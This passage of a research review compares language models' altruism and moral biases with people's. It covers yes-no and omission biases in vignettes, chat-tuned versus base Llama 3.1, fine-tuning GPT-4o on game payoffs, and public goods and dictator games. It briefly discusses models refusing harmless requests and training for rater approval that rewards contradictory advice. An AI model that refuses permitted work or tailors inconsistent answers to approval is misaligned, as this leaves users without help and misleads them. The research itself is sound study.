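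For the answer word and its position alone to produce the jump in Study 1, a model would need a gap of about 84 points on a balanced question. The four models in the 2025 comparison probably leaned towards "no" too weakly for that. But Sonnet 4.5 had a gap of 91 points, so the word and its position alone could produce a similar jump in that model. Anyone who repeats Study 1 with newer models would have to measure the yes-no bias of each one.

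A single correction for all models would add more error than it removed. If a researcher subtracted Haiku 4.5's estimated bias from Luna's 82% in the table, Luna would appear to choose altruism only 41% of the time, less often than people. For Sonnet 5, the correction would shift the estimate in the wrong direction. Even a correction for a single model would not hold in general, because the bias changes with the reasoning setting and the type of question.

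Huang used Haiku 4.5's answers to the original dilemmas to predict its biases on ten new ones before looking at the new answers. The predicted average effect of the word was −44 points and the observed effect was −49. For position, the predicted effect was −37 and the observed effect was −32. The predictions for individual dilemmas were poor, with correlations of 0.20 for the word and 0.39 for position. Correcting for bias this way might work for an average over many stories, but it would be unreliable for nine, and even less reliable for the few in which altruism requires an act.

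It is better to ask about every story in both directions and both printed orders, as in the four-question design, and combine the answers separately for each model. Averaging the percentages isn't enough, because with Sonnet 4.5's gap the average of 99% and 16% is about 57%, far below the 80% we started with. Averaging the log-odds recovers the 80% in this example, but it requires many samples when a rate is close to 100%.

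People should get the same questions, but their answers would probably need much less correction. Their yes-no gap in Study 3 was small, so most of the error in a measured difference between people and models probably comes from the models.

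## Comparisons of models before and after chat training

Lee and colleagues and Huang tested only chat-tuned models, so their results can't show whether the biases come from chat training or from the ordinary text models learn from first. Cheung and colleagues addressed this in Study 4 by comparing three versions of Meta's Llama 3.1: the base model, the chat-tuned version, and Centaur, which was trained on people's choices in psychology experiments. According to Dolan, the chat-tuned version showed strong omission and yes-no biases, while the base model and Centaur did not.

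Study 4 also included Centaur, a version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 trained further on about 10 million responses from 160 experiments to predict what people do in experiments described in words. Comparing only the base and chat-tuned models would have left open whether any further training produces the biases. Centaur did not show them, which suggests that the content of the training matters. A model that imitates people well should still have a little omission bias, because people do, and Dolan's description rules out only a strong one in Centaur.

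The researchers say only that the biases "likely arise" from fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, in this case for chatbot use. The abstract describes Studies 2 and 3 as preregistered but not Study 4, which Cheung (2025) announced on social media in December 2024 as a new part of the existing preprint.

The abstract, Cheung's posts and the press accounts describe the result only in words, without the prompts, the number of stories or the size of any bias. It is therefore unclear whether chat training created the biases or amplified smaller ones already present in the base model.

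### The source of the altruism

Study 4 does not appear to have measured altruism in the collective-action stories. Cheung describes it as an investigation of the yes-no bias and the amplified omission bias, and the abstract and Dolan's account also mention only those two. The study therefore helps to locate the source of these confounds but not of the excess altruism, and it did not test the suggestion that training for helpfulness and harmlessness produced the altruistic answers.

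The result still narrows the possibilities. Suppose the chat-tuned Llama matched the four-model average in Study 1. On the additive reading, it then has a lean towards altruism of 2.44 in log-odds and an equally large pull towards inaction. Chat training could have added either influence, both or neither, and each possibility predicts different answers from the base model. **The rates below are predictions, and nobody has measured them.**

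| What chat training added | Base model's altruism, no act required | Base model's altruism, act required |
|---|---|---|
| Only the pull towards inaction | 92% | 92% |
| Only the lean towards altruism | 92% | 8% |
| Both | 50% | 50% |
| Neither | 99.25% | 50% |

If the base model's lack of a strong omission bias carries over to the collective-action stories, the outcomes in the second and fourth rows are unlikely. The remaining possibilities are that the base model was already much more altruistic than the human sample, or that chat training added the altruism along with the preference for inaction. Testing the base model on the nine stories would help tell these apart, and other researchers could do this because Meta publishes both versions of Llama 3.1.

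### Other differences between the versions

A base model only continues text, so Study 4 may have prompted the base and chat-tuned models differently, and some of the difference in bias could come from the prompts. Researchers could check whether the bias depends on the chat format by also giving the chat-tuned model the base model's prompt. If the bias remained, it would be easier to attribute to training.

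A base model could also seem unbiased because its answers are close to random. In Huang's formula, the same shift towards "no" produces a smaller gap when a model's answers change more gradually with its view of the story. For example, a chat-tuned model might have a yes-no gap of 33.7 points, the largest that 404 Media reports for Study 3, on a story about which it is undecided. A base model with the same shift, but answers that change five times as gradually, would have a gap of only 7 points. In that case, chat training would have made the model more decisive without adding a lean towards "no".

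Random answers could hide omission bias, depending on how Cheung and colleagues measured it. A model that answered every question at random would say "no" to both versions of a story 25% of the time. If the researchers counted such pairs, as Lee and colleagues say they did in Study 2, a base model with a rate well below 25% can't have been answering at random. If they instead compared the rates of action and inaction, a random model would look unbiased.

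Chat training also involves several steps. Developers use example conversations and people's ratings, and they typically teach the model to decline harmful requests. Any of these steps could produce a lean towards "no". Many examples of declining, for instance, might make "no" a more likely answer even to harmless questions. Comparing the model before and after all the steps can't show which one is responsible.

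All three versions come from one model family, and chat-tuned models from the same family can differ greatly, as the small and large Llama 3.1 did in OMIT. Lee and colleagues did not test the base models, but chat training can have raised the larger model's "no to both" rate by at most 11 points on those stories, because the rate after training was only 11.0%. If Study 4 used the 70-billion version, which would match Centaur, then the "strong" omission bias must depend heavily on the choice of stories or prompts.

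Results from other companies' models further weaken any general claim about chat training. Gemini-2.0-Flash leaned towards "yes" in OMIT, and GPT-4o did not lean towards "no" in the preprint. Chat training probably produced or strengthened Llama 3.1's biases, but other developers' training can have different effects.

### Raters who see one answer at a time

Maier told Dolan that developers had induced the biases by trying to make the model behave well. He argues that people's ratings of a model's replies are not enough to detect or avoid these biases, and that developers should also test systematically for inconsistent answers, as cognitive psychologists do. According to a passage from the paper quoted by 404 Media, the intuitions of laypeople and developers "can be a bad guide to moral AI".

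Maier is right that ratings of single replies can miss inconsistency. In the story about the roommate and the important call, one rater might see the model advise against leaving the meeting, and another might see it advise against staying. Each rater could find the advice sensible without knowing about the other reply.

But a failure to detect a bias doesn't explain where it came from. Ratings can push a model towards "no" only if raters favour "no" at least slightly. Suppose 52% of raters prefer "no" both when the question is whether to leave the meeting and when it is whether to stay. A model that answers "no" to both questions gives the more popular answer each time and averages 52% approval. A consistent model gives the popular answer to one question and the unpopular answer to the other, so it averages 50%. Training for approval would therefore reward the contradiction. If training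 continued until the model always gave the more popular answer, a 4-point gap among raters would become a 100-point gap in the model.

This would explain how a model could acquire a much larger bias than the people who trained it, and a 4-point gap is close to the 4.6 points that 404 Media reports for people in Study 3. However, the human gap could be due to chance, and it measures what people would choose, which may differ from what they like to hear from a chatbot. If raters had no lean, both models would average 50% and the ratings would favour neither. The explanation also has to account for chat-tuned models that lean towards "yes". Companies may give their raters different instructions, but nobody has shown that this causes the different biases.

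This mechanism also fails to reproduce the altruism rates in Study 1. If raters were evenly divided about self-sacrifice and slightly preferred inaction, training for approval would push altruism towards 100% when it requires no action and towards 0% when it does. The models' altruism rate stayed at about half when action was required. The mechanism could explain this only if raters also liked altruistic advice, which is plausible because they give up nothing by approving of someone else's sacrifice.

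A developer could test Maier's explanation by training three copies of one base model. The first would learn only from example conversations. The second would also learn from ratings of single replies, and the third from ratings by people who see the answers to both versions of a question together. If Maier is right, the biases should be largest in the second copy. If they are already large in the first, the ratings are not the main cause.

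### Training GPT-4o on payoffs

Study 4 can't show how easily training changes a model's willingness to give something up for others, but an experiment with economic games provides some evidence. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025) further trained GPT-4o, which OpenAI had already chat-tuned, on answers calculated from payoffs.

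Their main game was a prisoner's dilemma, a two-player collective-action problem, in which the second player sees the first player's move before choosing. In one version, each player gets 65 points if both cooperate and 25 if both defect. If only one cooperates, that player gets 10 and the other gets 90. A second player who answers cooperation with cooperation therefore gives up 25 points to give the other player 55 more.

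Before the extra training, GPT-4o cooperated in response to cooperation 98% of the time across six versions of the game, compared with 31% for the 112 people who had played the same versions in an earlier experiment. Its choices hardly changed with the stakes, and it still cooperated 90% of the time in the version where doing so left it 45 points worse off.

Lu and colleagues then trained two new versions of the model on 400 examples each. Every example described a prisoner's dilemma with different payoffs and gave a worked calculation of the best move. For the self-interested version, the best move was the one that earned the model the most points. For the moral version, the calculation gave equal weight to the model's own expected points and to what it would earn if the other player adopted the same strategy. Both calculations assumed that the other player cooperated as often as people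 had in the earlier experiment.

| Choice | People | GPT-4o | Self-interested version | Moral version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates when moving first | 30% | 97% | 100% | 98% |
| Cooperates after the other player cooperates | 31% | 98% | 0% | 89% |
| Cooperates after the other player defects | 6% | 2% | 0% | 6% |
| Returns money in a trust game | 33% | 95% | 55% | 88% |

After training on only 400 examples, the self-interested version stopped reciprocating cooperation altogether. Instructions alone were much less effective. GPT-4o still cooperated at a high rate when Lu and colleagues described it in the prompt as purely self-interested.

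The training was cruder than the calculations it used, however. The self-interested version always cooperated when moving first, although this usually earned fewer points given how it expected the other player to respond. Lu and colleagues suspect that their examples caused this, because many of them had payoffs that made cooperating first the best move. In one example, cooperating first is worth 47.16 points on average and defecting 43.72:

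0.28 × 81 + 0.72 × 34 = 47.16

0.11 × 90 + 0.89 × 38 = 43.72

The model seems to have learned the usual answer instead of the calculation. Chat training could similarly bias a model towards answering "no" if that were the right answer to enough of the example questions.

The self-interest also transferred poorly to other games. In the trust game, which was not in the training examples, the first player can invest money that then grows, and the second player can return a share or keep everything. A self-interested second player always keeps everything. The self-interested version returned money more often when keeping everything was worth more, between 24% and 40% of the time at 80 points and between 66% and 82% at 90 points.

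Training on a points game also changed GPT-4o's answers to a hypothetical question about sacrifice, which is much closer to the vignettes in Study 1 than the game is. Lu and colleagues asked the models about buying self-driving cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save more lives. Many people want others to buy such cars but would rather not own one. The original GPT-4o consistently put others ahead of itself, even with a lot at stake. The self-interested version became less willing to buy such a car when family members would be riding in it. Lu and colleagues also report that the training made GPT-4o better at resisting attempts to bypass its safety rules and less likely to refuse harmless requests, although none of the training examples concerned either.

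Lu and colleagues speculate that general training for helpfulness and harmlessness may have produced the original GPT-4o's preference for others. Their experiment can't test this because it began after that training, and a comparison would need GPT-4o's base model. It does show that training on a few hundred examples can change a model from almost always returning cooperation to never doing so. A high altruism rate may therefore depend on details of one developer's training, and could change substantially in the next version even if the developer didn't intend it.

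## Altruism measured without a yes-no question

In Study 1, the excess altruism appeared only where altruism meant doing nothing, which is usually also the answer "no". If the models' leanings towards inaction and "no" produced all of it, it should disappear in studies where neither is an option. Researchers have tested this by having a model choose between two described actions or by asking it for an amount.

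### Choosing between A and B

In *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?*, Andric (2025) tested 24 models on 17 short scenarios. Each model answered A or B to choose between an option that favoured the chooser and one that favoured somebody else, such as relaxing on a free Saturday or helping a neighbour move. Andric randomised the order of the options, so a model that always answered "B" would pick the altruistic one about half the time. A bias towards one letter could therefore make a generous model look less generous, but could not by itself push its score well above 50%.

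The models chose the altruistic option 65.6% of the time on average, with rates ranging from 47.9% for Mistral Nemo to 85.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The rates for single models are rough. Each model was given every scenario three times, which should produce 51 answers, but most of the published rates match fractions of 48 (85.4% is 41 out of 48) and not fractions of 51, so one scenario may have been dropped. Andric also set the temperature to 0.1, at which an answer with a 60% probability at temperature 1 comes up 98% of the time. Repeating a scenario therefore adds little information, and a model's rate is roughly a count over 16 or 17 scenarios. Changing the answer to one scenario moves the rate by about six points.

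In a pilot study, Andric included a third, "balanced" option, and every model chose it every time, so Andric removed it to force a commitment. The 65.6% therefore shows which extreme the models prefer when no compromise is available. For example, one scenario asks whether a friend with $100 should keep all of it or donate all of it, and a model that would recommend donating $20 cannot give that answer. A yes-no question about watering a lawn has the same limitation, since it leaves out watering once a week.

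Andric's paper gives one example from each of its five categories of scenario. In four of them, altruism requires an act: donating the money, helping the neighbour, sharing an insight with a rival for a promotion, or swimming out to a drowning stranger. The fifth is an anonymous split of $10, either $10 and nothing or $5 each, with no default. If the other twelve scenarios are similar, neither a preference for inaction nor a preference for the word "no" would explain why the models chose altruism more than half the time, because the first would have lowered the altruism rate and the second could not have affected it. Andric has published the code, so other researchers can check the remaining scenarios.

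GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 chose altruism 74% of the time on average. They are probably closely related to three of the models in Study 1, which chose it about half the time when it required an act. The scenarios differ too much to conclude much from the gap, but it doesn't suggest that these models become selfish when they have to recommend doing something.

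Andric had no human sample, so we can't tell whether 74% or 65.6% is more altruistic than people would be. The comparison with 50% shows only that the models were not answering at random. People might, for example, choose to help the neighbour 80% of the time but to donate the whole $100 only 10% of the time. Some of the scoring is also debatable. For example, advising a weak swimmer to wait for help counts as self-interested.

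To reduce hedging, Andric worded the prompts as requests for advice to a friend. Like the advice prompts in Study 1, they therefore measure what a model recommends to somebody else.

Andric also had the models rate how strongly they agreed with 15 statements about their own altruism. The ratings averaged 77.5% when converted to percentages, and Andric concludes that models overestimate their altruism by about 12 points. The ratings are weak evidence for this conclusion because agreement counts as altruistic for 12 of the 15 statements. A model that agreed completely with every statement would score 80%, close to the actual average.

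### The public goods game

In a public goods game, each player receives money or points and decides how much to put into a shared pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool and divides it equally among all the players, whether or not they contributed. The multiplier is greater than one but smaller than the number of players, so the group does best if everyone contributes, but each player earns more by contributing nothing.

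A public goods game poses the same kind of problem as the drought, but the costs and benefits are written out and the answer can be an amount of money. For example, a prompt in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the model $20, explains that it will earn whatever it keeps plus half of everything the four players contribute, and asks for only a whole number.

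Other researchers ask models to choose between contributing points and keeping them. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) put models in groups of four with 100 points each. The model could contribute all of its points to a pool or none, and the pool was doubled and split equally. A player who contributes 100 points gets 50 back, and each of the other three players gains 50. Li and Shirado also ran a dictator game, in which the model decides how many of its 100 points to give to a partner who has none. They compared models from five families with and without reasoning, and ran each game 100 times per model.

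| Models (without reasoning / with reasoning) | Contributed to the pool | Average gift in the dictator game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / o1 | 96% / 20% | 50% / 42% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash Thinking | 100% / 2% | 47% / 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 / DeepSeek-R1 | 23% / 0% | 49% / 28% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet / with extended thinking | 99% / 93% | 41% / 32% |
| Qwen3-30B / with extended thinking | 64% / 0% | 50% / 10% |

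The average contribution rate was 76% without reasoning and 23% with it, but model families differed a lot. Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly always contributed, with or without reasoning, while DeepSeek-V3 usually kept its points even without reasoning.

The two models in a pair can differ in other ways, so Li and Shirado also varied the amount of reasoning in GPT-4o alone. It contributed 96% of the time when it answered directly, but only 33% when they had it work through 15 steps first. When they had it reconsider its first answer, the rate fell to about 40%. Reasoning therefore seems to reduce contributions, at least in this model.

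A preference for inaction can't explain the high contribution rates without reasoning, because keeping the points is the closest thing to doing nothing in this game. A preference for the first option might explain them, because contributing was option A and Li and Shirado did not randomise the order, which they leave to future work. In a similar game, the prisoner's dilemma, Bin Tareaf (2026) swapped the order of the two actions without changing anything else, and cooperation by Qwen3-14B fell by 58 percentage points (*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*).

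The dictator game avoids this problem because the answer is a number. Models without reasoning gave away 47% on average, compared with a human average of 28%, which Bin Tareaf takes from a meta-analysis. This is fairly good evidence that some models give more than people do even when they can't answer "no", choose a letter or leave things as they are. Models with reasoning gave away 28% on average, the same as people. The exact match is partly luck, since the five models ranged from 10% to 42%, but the result gives no reason to think that reasoning models are more generous than people.

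Even the points that models without reasoning give away may not reflect much concern for the partner. GPT-4o split the points equally in 99% of its trials, which looks like the "balanced" answer that every model chose in Andric's pilot. A model that habitually recommends even splits would give more than people do in a dictator game, but it might still refuse a sacrifice that leaves it with less than the other player.

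### Which human rate to compare with

Models can look more or less generous than people depending on the rules the people played under. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had groups of seven copies of a model play 15 rounds. In each round, every player received 20 tokens, chose how many to contribute to a pool, and shared the pool after the researchers multiplied it by 1.6. Before contributing, players chose between a group whose members could reward or punish each other and one whose members could not. The researchers compared the models with people who had played a similar game in an earlier experiment.

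| Player | Average contribution (out of 20) | Choices of 5 tokens or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | not reported |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 12.6 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low | 9.3 | 7% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |

Every model without reasoning contributed more than any of the reasoning models, which agrees with Li and Shirado. However, o3-mini contributed more on average as its reasoning effort rose. The results for o1-preview and for o3-mini at high effort come from a single run each, so they are less reliable than the others.

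Only Llama 3.3 70B matched the human contribution, so models show no excess altruism in this comparison, but in the last rounds 93% of the people had joined the group that could punish, where contributing little was risky. Without punishment, people contribute about half of their points in the first round and about 15% by the tenth, according to figures Bin Tareaf collected. GPT-4o contributed 69% of its tokens, well below people under threat of punishment and far above people in the tenth round of a game without it.

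Bin Tareaf compared open-weight models, which anyone can download, with these human figures. Eleven models completed a ten-round public goods game without punishment, again giving amounts as answers. In the first round, eight of the eleven contributed within ten percentage points of the human 50%. In the last round, one contributed nothing and the other ten contributed between 48% and 100%, compared with 15% for humans.

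A vignette asks for one decision with no history, so the first round is the better comparison, and most of these models showed no excess altruism in it. The gap in the last round may be due more to the other players' behaviour. Contributions in human groups tend to fall as people react to free riders, but a group of copies of a generous model has no free riders. However, *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) reports that cooperation among models started at roughly 40–60% and declined over ten rounds, more steeply with Vietnamese prompts than with English ones.

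### Newer models

Models may also have become less altruistic since Study 1. Andric's results can be used to check this, because older and newer models answered the same scenarios with the same prompts.

| Developer | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 85.4% | Claude Opus 4.5: 64.6% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 77.1% | Gemini 3 Pro (preview): 63.8% |
| Meta | Llama 3.1 70B: 64.6% | Llama 4 Maverick: 52.1% |
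| OpenAI | GPT-4o: 70.8% | GPT-5.1: 77.1% |

Models from three of the four developers became less altruistic, by 13 to 21 points, while OpenAI's became slightly more altruistic. One scenario is worth about six points, so only Anthropic's drop is too large to come from a change in two or three scenarios. Even Anthropic's models don't show a steady decline, since Claude 3 Haiku, which is older than all the Anthropic models in the table, scored 60.4%.

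The games suggest a much sharper change. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in four one-shot games that set self-interest against the common good, including a three-player public goods game. The newer models, among them Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, chose the selfish option almost every time, as did models that were not using built-in reasoning. GPT-4o, the oldest of the six, cooperated about half the time in the other games but kept its points in about 80% of the public goods games.

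Tewolde and colleagues note that earlier studies had found this behaviour mainly in reasoning models. They speculate that developers now train all their models on text produced by reasoning models. However, they instructed every model to maximise its own points. Contributing in this game would have meant disobeying that instruction, so a model's refusal to contribute is weak evidence of what it would do for the group without an assigned goal.

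The set-up can greatly affect how often a model contributes, even when the model's generation stays the same. GPT-4o contributed 96% of the time in Li and Shirado's experiment but only about 20% of the time in Tewolde and colleagues', although contributors got back half of what they put in under both sets of rules. One likely reason is that Tewolde and colleagues told the model to maximise points. That may not be enough to explain the gap, because GPT-4o still cooperated at a high rate in the prisoner's dilemma when Lu and colleagues described the model as purely self-interested. Tewolde and colleagues also had GPT-4o reason step by step, which had cut its contributions by about two thirds in Li and Shirado's experiment.

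Reasoning does not always make models selfish. Li, Jia and Zhao (2025), in *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society*, simulated a city in which 225 copies of a model chose where to live. Residents were happiest in a neighbourhood that was half full, and a move that suited one resident could reduce the city's total happiness. The researchers asked each resident to consider both its own happiness and the city's total. DeepSeek-R1, which never contributed in Li and Shirado's public goods game, consistently put the city first, as did Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models o1-mini and o3-mini mostly put themselves first, but became more altruistic when the residents could post on a shared message board. Mentioning the common good in the prompt may be enough to make some reasoning models weigh it.

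To find out whether newer models are really less generous, researchers would have to give old and new models the same game, with no goal in the prompt and with reasoning both on and off. Tewolde and colleagues' results are still a reason not to assume that later models are as generous as GPT-4o's generation.

### Defaults in games with amounts

A question that asks for an amount avoids the word "no", but it can still contain a default. In *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026) had seven models, including GPT-5.4, play a game in which each of four players contributes between 0 and 30 points. Everyone benefits if the total reaches 60; otherwise, the players lose what they contributed. A fair share is therefore 15 points.

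In some versions, the researchers added a line to the prompt showing a pre-filled contribution of 0, 15 or 30, which the model could change. With neutral wording, the line raised the probability of the pre-filled amount by 41 percentage points on average. When the researchers instead worded the line as an invitation to select whatever number the model preferred, the average increase was only 15 points. However, GPT-5.4 and Gemma 4 31B hardly responded to the pre-filled amount in this game.

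GPT-5.4 did respond in a second game, in which players take points from a shared resource. Taking about 11 points each is best for the group, and about 18 is the self-interested choice. The researchers set the default to 26, an amount that neither the group's interest nor self-interest supports. GPT-5.4 gave 26 a probability of 27% when the prompt described it as pre-selected and 88% when the prompt described it as pre-filled, although the model could change it in both versions.

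A pre-filled 30 in the first game could therefore make a model look generous, and a pre-filled 0 could make it look selfish. This resembles the jump in Study 1 but may have a different cause. A model might treat a number in the prompt as a recommendation, but Montero-Porras and colleagues say their design can't identify the mechanism. The public goods games described earlier avoid this problem because they have no pre-filled amounts.

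### Differences between games and stories

Even a carefully designed game can't replace the nine stories in Study 1, partly because its payoffs are exact. Exact payoffs prevent a model from looking more altruistic than people just by estimating the value of one contribution more realistically, as it might in the drought story. But they also encourage calculation, which in a one-shot game favours keeping the points. A model could sincerely recommend saving water and still keep its points.

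In a game with several rounds, a selfish player can benefit from contributing early, because others may respond by contributing later. Li and Shirado deliberately did not tell the models whether there would be another round, even in their single-round games, so some of GPT-4o's 96% could be an investment in future cooperation. In the drought story, a household that sacrifices its lawn would not be repaid by others.

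The games also lack a moral story. Their points don't go to anyone in need, whereas the vignettes mention a drought, people in need and a job that helps others. These details could easily make a model more altruistic, and might matter more to a model than to a person. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues added a narrative to their game and found broadly the same behaviour in the two models they tested, Llama 3.3 70B and o1-mini. Bin Tareaf, however, found that changes to the content of the prompts, such as giving the players a personality or calling the two actions fair and exploitative, shifted the models' behaviour in 56 of 111 comparisons. Changes to the layout or order of the same information did so in only 8 of 71.

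Researchers could test the effect of question format by posing one problem in several formats. The drought vignette would work well because it is already a public goods game. The pool doubles, as in Li and Shirado's game, but a hundred households share it instead of four players. People and models could answer it as a story with a yes-no question, as a choice between two lettered options in random order, and as an amount of water to save. If the models' excess altruism came from the yes-no format, it would appear in the first version and disappear in the other two.
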